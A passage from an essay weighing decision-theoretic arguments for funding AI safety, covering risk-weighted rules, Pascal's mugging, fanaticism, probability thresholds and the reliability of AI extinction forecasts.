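When *r*(*p*) is *p*, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as *p*². *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of choosing between 30 units of something good for certain and a 50% chance of 100 units. The gamble has an expected value of 50. With the squared weight it is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the cautious person takes the 30, which most of us would consider reasonable.

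Suppose safety work raises the chance of a good outcome from AI from 99% to 99.5%. The squared weight rises from 0.9801 to 0.9900, an increase of 0.0099 instead of 0.005, so the work counts about twice as much as under expected value. This can change a decision. The research programme described at the start lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%. It failed the test because it cost $10 trillion and was worth $8 trillion in expected lives. With the squared weight, it is worth about $15.8 trillion and passes.

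The same increase of half a percentage point, from 10% to 10.5%, counts only about a fifth as much as it does under expected value. With this weight, caution raises the value of a small improvement when the chance of a good outcome is above 50% and lowers it when the chance is below that. Buchak's rule and the logarithmic example represent caution differently, but both give more reason to pay for safety to someone who thinks disaster is unlikely than to someone who thinks it likely. Squaring the probability at most doubles the value of reducing a risk, so it can't justify a programme whose benefits are a hundredth of its cost.

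Many decision theorists reject Buchak's rule because it violates independence, the principle that if two gambles have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result shouldn't affect the choice between them. People who violate independence may make a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Buchak denies that rationality requires independence, since a person may reasonably care about the whole spread of outcomes. Those who side with her critics can still accept the insurance argument, but they can't use her rule to strengthen it.

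### When extinction is not the worst outcome

So far, the good outcome has been survival and the bad one extinction. Pettigrew adds futures that are worse than extinction, and finds that caution can then favour letting humanity die out. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and assumes the following:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
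| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

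Buchak's rule for several outcomes starts with the value of the worst one. It then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With the squared weight, the donation's extra chance of a middling future is worth about 2 million happy years. Its extra chance of a long, happy future is worth only about 20,000, because squaring a probability of 1 in 100,000 reduces it almost to zero. Its extra chance of a long, miserable future subtracts about 20 million happy years. Under this rule, the donation therefore does more harm than good, and a charity that worked towards a painless end for humanity would be a better choice.

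Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to such a charity. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the example's theory of value, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, or with judging actions by their outcomes at all. He stays neutral on which conclusion to draw.

He offers two reasons why a moral choice might follow a cautious rule. The first is that people may be entitled to use the same attitude to risk in moral choices as in private ones. The second is that the choice should reflect the attitudes of everyone it affects, perhaps with extra weight for the most cautious. Mogensen (2022) makes a related argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. When we choose for other people, we should defer to their attitudes to risk if we know them, and choose cautiously if we don't. We know nothing about the attitudes of people in the distant future,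 so we should choose cautiously for them, and survival exposes them to serious risks.

Pettigrew's result depends on the assumption that preventing extinction makes misery more likely in the same proportion as happiness. He recognizes that people who work to prevent extinction also try to improve the future, and this can reverse the result. The donation in his example reduces the probability of extinction by a thousandth of its level. If it also reduced the probability of the miserable future by the same proportion, donating would be better under the squared rule by about 2 billion happy years.

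It isn't obvious whether AI safety work would make a miserable future more or less likely. Better alignment could prevent an AI from ruling over people who suffer. But Pettigrew suggests that people in the miserable future might be slaves of a small oligarchy, and AI that reliably obeys its owners could help an oligarchy stay in power. A cautious person therefore has reason to care which safety work they pay for, and to include work that makes it harder for anyone to seize control. The problem hardly arises for someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

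### The wish to make a difference

Many people who call themselves risk-averse give to the poor instead of working to prevent extinction, because they want to be sure of doing some good. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this reasoning works only if people are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. Ordinary risk aversion concerns how well the world goes, whoever is responsible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Greaves explained that humanity will either go extinct early or it won't, and one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing which happens, so anyone who badly wants to make some difference should do something else.

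The two attitudes can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or nobody would survive a disaster without your help. Plan A saves one extra person either way, so it gives equal chances of 1 and 11 survivors. Plan B leads to 12 survivors if nobody would otherwise have lived, but only 1 if ten would have. Its equal chances of 1 and 12 survivors are better than plan A's. But plan A is certain to add one survivor, while plan B may add 12 or cause 9 more deaths. A person who dislikes risk in the difference they make may therefore choose plan A, even though it gives the world worse prospects.

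Greaves and colleagues also find that people with this attitude can collectively defeat their own purpose. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 lives. Each gamble will probably achieve nothing, but if they all gamble, they save 2,000 lives on average and have about a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000. The benefits of AI safety work are less independent than these gambles, because all of it aims at the same few events.

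The same wish can lead people to hope for the wrong things. In another example from the paper, Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he saves 6 people and 14 still die. If it is mild, he saves 2 and 1 still dies. Jon hopes for the severe one because he would save more lives. The paper compares him to a patient who hopes for a worse illness because treatment would then add more years of life. It claims that such a desire isn't benevolence, which is a concern that people's lives go well, but it doesn't claim that the desire is always immoral.

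This answers *Rethinking expected value*, where the preference for a certain rescue is largely about the rescuer's own success. A homeowner who replaces old wiring wants the house to stand and will be just as happy if the old wiring would have lasted, because they don't need to be the reason it stands.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people would set probabilities aside altogether and use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule seems suited to dangers like AI, where nobody can observe the probabilities. If unrestricted development might end in extinction and a permanent ban could not, maximin favours the ban, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion and the ban would forgo most of the benefits of AI.

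Maximin is less favourable to ordinary safety work. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% leaves the worst case unchanged, so maximin gives no reason to pay for it. In the example with wealth of 100, paying for prevention when the loss remains possible lowers the worst result from 50 to 45, so maximin forbids the payment. The rule can support a refuge, which makes the worst case less bad, or a measure that eliminates a danger, but not the gradual reduction in risk on which the insurance argument depends.

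The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a terrible guide to regulation, but he allowed exceptions. Sometimes the worst case is so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also recommend eliminating it, and maximin is then harmless but adds nothing. Maximin may be useful in its own right when regulators can't assign probabilities, or when extreme outcomes are unusually likely. Even then, Sunstein hesitated to apply it if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would give up a chance of enormous gains, which he called miracles. Advanced AI may offer such gains, so an inability to estimate the risk isn't enough to justify maximin.

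Sunstein made a broader objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that we should act against possible serious harms before we have proof of them. In its strong form, the principle forbids any action that might cause a disaster. But inaction might cause one too. Without advanced AI, we could fail to stop a pandemic that AI would have helped contain. The principle then forbids both building AI and refusing to build it. People usually overlook this because they notice only one of the dangers.

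Weaker versions avoid the contradiction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, their costs and benefits still have to be compared. Uncertainty also doesn't always justify more protection now. Peter cites a model by Giovanni Immordino in which better information about the size of a loss has no predictable effect on self-protection in general, but reduces it in one standard case.

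### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price defends a more modest form of precaution. Price (2023) proposes his article's title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He wrote the article after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on the risks AI poses today. Price sees no need to choose between future and present risks.

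His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had predicted such a failure six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous, and their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and the managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that its goal was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Engineers who spoke to the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two of their 135 flights had ended in disaster.

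The example shows how badly an organization can underestimate a risk when its experts' warnings are inconvenient, but not how often such warnings are right, because launches that engineers delayed needlessly get much less attention. Price also admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and when he wrote, no institution was clearly responsible for settling the question.

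Price argues that in this disagreement, those who want to dismiss an extinction risk need much better evidence than those who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing it would be the worse mistake. Emergency rooms likewise examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is would be much worse. Criminal courts err in the other direction, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Worley follows the same principle in preferring to reject a good system rather than trust a bad one.

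This supports a low bar for investigating a risk, since investigating takes few resources. The bar for acting against the risk should depend on what we would give up by acting, and Price goes further than his principle justifies. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of AI wiping out humanity. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths. If AI would save far more lives than that through better medicine, a slightly higher risk could be worth taking by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Someone who counts future generations, or is very averse to risk, might still accept Price's limit, but they would need to argue for it.

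He considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything, since we can always imagine a worse catastrophe. He answers that we must rely on experts to tell us which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities people assign to AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works for the 5% or 10% that many AI researchers give, and for the optimist's 1%, but it is less useful to someone whose estimate is one in a billion.

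### Losses without an upper limit

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman pointed out that the expected loss depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose each step up in severity is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad. Each step then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total has no limit. If each step were only a tenth as likely, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman argued that our ignorance about the climate leaves a "fat tail" of the first kind. A risk-averse society could then be willing to give up almost anything for a little extra security in the worst case, because the possibility of near-total ruin would outweigh everything else in its calculation.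 He called this result the dismal theorem.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Probability has to fall slowly enough as outcomes become more extreme, and the harm from losing consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also pointed out that people don't behave as if these conditions held, since they accept small chances of catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, without spending everything they have to reduce them.

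Weitzman knew that a limit on the possible loss would make the expected loss finite, and he discussed setting one by extending the value of a statistical life to civilization as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen. For AI, counting only people now alive gives a natural limit of about 8 billion lives, so a fat tail can make the expected loss very large but not infinite.

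## Whether the argument gives too much weight to tiny probabilities

Even a finite loss can be so large that a tiny chance of preventing it seems to outweigh everything else. Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost anything, because we can imagine some unlikely way for nearly any proposal to save humanity.

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this objection in 2015, after attending a Google conference for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his report for the news site Vox. Attendees told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk matters more than global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews wrote that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

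Matthews also had no faith that we could tell apart the tiny probabilities on which the case for donating depends. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Matthews supposes that a donation cuts the risk of doom by 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation. If it cuts the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵ instead, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life.

Some people did hold the view he attacked. Karnofsky (2016), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met mainly argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity.

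### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

The threat is a problem for the common method of assigning higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses. A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the stranger can increase the threatened harm much faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason strictly in this way would focus on such threats and ignore everything else. He wouldn't have paid the five dollars himself, but he couldn't say which rule justified refusing, and he presented the case as an unsolved puzzle.

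*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres and offers to bring back 20,000 the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. Bigger promises are often less credible, so they need not have a higher expected value. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

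A later version replaces the magic with extinction. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organization is about to release a deadly plague. The stranger says that the brewery supplying the pub also makes the only vaccine and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying him a pint would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague a probability of 1 in a billion, and the rest of the story 1 in a million. With 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway and lowers the value by 99%, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

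The stranger then points out that nobody needs to tell such stories, because every action has some tiny chance of destroying humanity. A shopper driving to one supermarket might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other supermarket's bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a rasher mood. These possibilities are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and with so many lives at stake, even the smallest remaining difference is enough to determine where we should shop. If the reasoning that supports AI safety also makes the choice of a supermarket a matter of human survival, it gives us little reason to single out AI safety.

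### The risk and the chance of making a difference

Supporters of AI safety usually reply that the risk isn't tiny. Pascal was almost certain that the mugger was lying, whereas many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that Matthews confuses deep uncertainty with deep scepticism. Doubt about whether safety research works is no reason to put its chance of success at 10⁻⁵⁰, because a number that low would require extraordinary confidence that it fails.

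In April 2026 one writer pointed out that the usual reply relies on the probability of disaster, when what matters is the probability that acting would prevent it. Imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is perhaps a 1 in a trillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that the coin will settle the fate of 10 trillion people. When you call this a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. His answer wouldn't persuade anyone to pay, because handing over the wallet would almost certainly not change how the coin lands.

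The size of a risk is different from the amount by which an action reduces it. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a donor whose donation lowers that risk by one part in a quadrillion can still be accused of falling for Pascal's mugging.

The writer still rejected comparing AI safety to a mugging, because an individual's chance of preventing a catastrophe is far higher than the chance that the stranger can do what he claims. How AI will turn out is not yet settled, and almost anyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. Being that close is weak evidence that an individual's chance is high, since a chain of acquaintances may pass on very little influence. If each of four people has a 1 in 10 chance of changing what the next one does, the chance of changing what the last one does is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is 1 in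 100 million. Even then, the change might not prevent a catastrophe.

Others defended the usual reply as an argument about what a government or society should do. A determined government could probably reduce a high risk substantially, but it is very doubtful that one person choosing a career could, so an argument addressed to that person should state the assumption that they can.

One reader added that a project with a small chance of preventing a disaster also has a small chance of causing one. Many people in the field think that some respected safety projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which. If a project has a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 in 10 million chance of causing one, its net effect is 1 in 10 million, a third of what its supporters might claim. The size of the stakes doesn't show which chance is greater, and if the two are equal, the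 project is worthless however much is at stake.

### How people treat risks of one in a million

We often act on very small probabilities. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, collects examples in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is below 1 in a million per flight. Airlines still give their aircraft a spare engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan before each flight what to do if one happens during take-off. One pilot's preparation lowers the risk of a fatal crash by even less than 1 in a million, yet passengers admire it. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to kill everyone, although Lewis puts the chance of such a collision at around 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century.

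He concludes that nobody should dismiss a probability of 1 in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging. He regards 1 in 10 billion as "reasonably pascalian" and leaves open where the boundary lies between them. If airlines spend too much on safety, he says, it's because the costs exceed the expected benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to count.

These precautions are also cheap for what they achieve. A 1 in a million risk of a crash that would kill 150 people amounts to 0.00015 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending up to $1,500 a flight to remove that risk. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar criticism of Greaves and MacAskill, who compare work for the distant future with wearing a seatbelt or a bicycle helmet. The risk of death is about 1 in a million for every 500 miles driven or 35 miles cycled, but a seatbelt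 costs almost nothing, so wearing one doesn't show that we should make an enormous sacrifice for a 1 in a million chance of something better. The examples support safety work that is worth its price when the stakes are ordinary, but they don't settle whether to pay for work that is worthwhile only because the stakes are so large.

### A chain of trades

This problem is harder to avoid than it may seem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of refusing to let tiny probabilities decide has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers their probability by 0.1%.

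| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- Recklessness: for any certain good, however great, an arbitrarily small chance of some finite, larger good is better.
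- Timidity: at some point, a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large.
- Non-transitivity: the second ticket can be better than the first, and the third better than the second, without the third being better than the first.

Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can make up for any slight fall in probability. We can therefore build a chain of tickets, each slightly less likely to win but better than the last, until the probability is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. The payoffs could also be lives saved. In *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Francis thinks timidity is especially hard to accept in that case, because each trade makes the expected number of lives saved almost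 ten times greater.

Caution alone doesn't stop tiny chances of huge prizes from dominating a decision. Buchak's rule allows us to square probabilities, so that a 1 in a million chance counts as only 1 in a trillion, but a prize more than a trillion times as good makes up for that. To avoid recklessness, we must either limit how much good outcomes can count or ignore small probabilities altogether.

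An upper limit on value has odd results. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life take a person very close to the limit, and that the person must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The limit implies that the person should choose the first, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

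Timidity can also make our choices depend on events we can't affect. Suppose a timid person prefers a 50.1% chance of saving a billion people to a 50% chance of saving that billion and a trillion more. Now suppose the billion live in a distant galaxy, where someone else has a 50% chance of saving them whatever we do. We are then choosing between a 0.1% chance of saving a billion and a 50% chance of saving a trillion. The second is obviously better, but in a case like this the timid person must choose the first, purely because of the possible rescue in the distant galaxy.

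Recklessness also has implications that are hard to accept. If a tiny chance of a long but finite life is better than a certain century, the same chance of an infinite life must be better still. So a reckless person will give up any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one, which is how Pascal argued for believing in God. Anyone who defends AI safety by accepting recklessness may therefore have to abandon safety research for something that offers a better chance of an infinite reward.

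### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness, more often called fanaticism, as the least bad of these choices. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000. One charity will certainly save a life by distributing bednets. Another studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future, and has a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. Fanaticism favours the positronium charity even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and it still does if the number of possible lives is finite but large enough.

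Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1 million. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. Such errors are a reason to distrust our feeling that fanaticism is absurd. But they are also a reason to distrust our feeling that each of the devil's trades is an improvement, and the argument for fanaticism assumes that each one is.

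His main argument is that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism may have to learn about the lives of people in ancient Egypt to decide what to do today, since those lives affect how close the world is to any limit on value. They must also sometimes rank one gamble above another while knowing that they would reverse the ranking whatever further information they received.

Russell (2021) replies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics can't consistently use the general principle behind the first complaint, which is that what happens far away should never change which local option is better. Suppose lottery *W* has a ½ chance of creating 2 happy lives, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on without end. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same chances, but each outcome has one life fewer (1, 3, 7, and so on), so *W* is better than either. The principle then implies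 that *W* here and another *W* in a distant galaxy are better than *X* here and *Y* there.

But *X* and *Y* can depend on the same coin tosses as *W*, plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, *X* gives 1 life and *Y* gives twice the result of *W*, minus 1. If it lands tails, they swap. *X* and *Y* each still have the right probabilities, and together they always give twice the result of *W*. So the same total would have to be better than itself. Russell shows that fanaticism can be defended with a restricted version of the principle, but he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson answers in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises he needs are still defensible.

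According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney takes a middle position, arguing that rationality may neither require nor forbid fanatical choices. If he is right, a donor could rationally either fund or decline to fund a project with a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. The insurance argument could then show that safety work at such odds is permissible, but not that anyone ought to pay for it.

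### Ignoring small enough probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man doesn't worry about that risk. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, and Nick Smith defended a similar one in 2014. Wilkinson explains that when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the version Smith prefers sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one. Under that version, we would never ignore an outcome in an ordinary choice, so it wouldn't stop Pascal from handing over his wallet.

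A rule that ignores every outcome below a set probability also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and a person who ignored them all would see no value in living. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best, cutting off the least likely portion at each end, and taking the expected value of the rest. They use the extremes only to break ties.

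The repaired rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in a million, the rule treats a slightly higher chance of saving one person as at least as good as a slightly lower chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests letting the weight of a probability fall smoothly to zero, so that a chance slightly above the threshold counts for almost nothing. This removes the abrupt change, but we still have to choose where the weight reaches zero.

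We also have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and one person's work lowers it to 0.99999%. The repaired rule applies the threshold to the probability of each outcome. The probability of catastrophe is still far above a threshold of 1 in a million, so the work keeps almost exactly its full value. Under this rule, supporters of AI safety are right to reply that the risk isn't tiny.

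However, the same rule would make us pay the stranger who promises to fix God's coin, because the chance of hell is about 50% whether we pay or not. To refuse him, we have to ignore the small chance that paying makes a difference. We would then have to apply the same test to the person who works on AI safety.

### One person or ten thousand

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety would together cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. On average, each of them would cut it by 1 in 10 million. A $100 donation would cut it by much less, 1 in a trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. The table compares these chances with four possible thresholds. Lewis proposes 1 in a million only as a level above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, so a chance below that level isn't necessarily too small.

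| Possible threshold | All 10,000 people (1 in 1,000) | One of them (1 in 10 million) | $100 donation (1 in a trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| 1 in 1 million (Lewis's safe level) | Counts | Below it | Below it |
| 1 in 10 billion ("reasonably pascalian" for Lewis) | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| 1 in 10²⁰ (a chance *Some thoughts on fanaticism* would ignore) | Counts | Counts | Counts |

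The group's combined effect passes every threshold, but whether one member's effect passes depends on the threshold we choose. If all 10,000 people apply Buffon's threshold to their own effect, none of them does the work. Together they then give up a reduction in risk that would save 8 million lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive.

Lewis illustrates the same difficulty with the example of crossing a road. He roughly estimates that each time someone crosses without looking both ways, the risk of injury is about 8 in a million. A person who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being injured at least once. Almost any danger looks negligible if we divide it into small enough parts, so it seems reasonable to judge repeated actions together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, following Monton, extends this to groups. A $10 donation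 might do almost nothing alone, but it should count if it is part of a collective effort that appreciably reduces the risk.

A commenter on the essay accepts the reasoning for one person's repeated choices but not for groups. If I talk myself out of wearing a seatbelt today, I will probably use the same excuse tomorrow, so my decision affects my total risk over many trips. My decision to donate has no comparable influence on what everyone else does about AI, so I can't count the effects of their actions as effects of mine.

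Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A government, foundation or large company chooses for many people at once, so it should consider their combined effect. Someone deciding whether to join has to consider what their own participation adds, but it would be strange to dismiss that as too small when the group's success comes entirely from individual contributions.

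Judging a group's contributions together doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. If a million people buy Balfour's stranger a pint, the chance that his story is true is still 1 in a quadrillion, because all the payments depend on the same fact. Contributions to safety can add up, as long as the problem is real and the work is useful. But if everyone follows the same mistaken approach, adding more people may not help.

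Voting is the usual comparison. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an election with 150 million voters, that is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million, lower than the AI worker's 1 in 10 million. Few people call campaign volunteers victims of a Pascal's mugging, though *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes an estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 of changing the result.

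The comparison with voting shows that a chance of 1 in 10 million is not too small to act on, but a career in safety research takes decades rather than the hour it takes to vote. A vote also does some good even if it doesn't decide the election, because politicians notice the size of a majority and democracy depends on people taking part. Safety research that doesn't prevent a catastrophe may have fewer side benefits, although some of it makes ordinary AI products more reliable.

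### Which versions the objection reaches

Counting only people now alive helps separate the versions of the insurance argument, because a mugger can't then inflate the stakes. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion budget passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk by 1.5 in 100,000. That reduction is 15 times Lewis's safe level, and the benefit goes mainly to living Americans. Anyone who rejects the budget by applying Buffon's threshold would also have to reject most of what airlines do about engine failure. A better objection is that the budget might not lower the risk by that much.

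The case for an individual to work on AI safety also holds without counting future generations. A 1 in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 800 lives in expectation. At $4,000 a life, saving 800 people with bednets would cost $3.2 million, more than most people could give away in a lifetime. But the worker has to believe that their chance of success is 1 in 10 million, and that other people wouldn't have done the same work without them.

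The objection is more serious for the $100 donor. A 1 in a trillion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of what the same $100 would save through bednets. AI safety becomes the better choice only if the donor also counts people who don't yet exist, though a modest 17 billion of them would make up the difference. But using the main estimate of 10²⁴ future people means multiplying one small probability by another. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and a population that fills the galaxy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever existing, the money has a 1 in a billion chance of bringing that population about.

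The insurance argument is weakest for extreme optimists. For someone who puts the total risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, eliminating it would save eight living people in expectation, worth $80 million at $10 million a life. That could justify a small programme. To justify a large one, an extreme optimist would have to multiply a probability of at most 1 in a billion by an astronomical number of future lives, and then explain why the money should go to AI safety instead of research on positronium.

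## Whether the probabilities are good enough to act on

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of catastrophe, and some critics think nobody has one worth using. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications, including far more spending and perhaps a halt to AI development, so they want to know where the 1% comes from. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. They don't object to researchers making the forecasts or companies using them privately.

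### Three ways to support a forecast

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a model or a record of good judgment. Insurers use past frequencies when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using past frequencies even for events that seem unique. By 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but forecasters could compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

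To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, people have looked at the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far are no better a guide. As titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend line through them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems people worry about.

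A good model can supply a probability for something nobody has ever seen. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones should occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable model exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when computers will match the computing power of the human brain, but these estimates depend on shaky assumptions about the brain and don't address whether people could control the AI.

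That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". We might trust a forecaster with a good record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction. We also can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates very small probabilities. If one forecaster always gave the correct probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, the second would overstate a 1 in a million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

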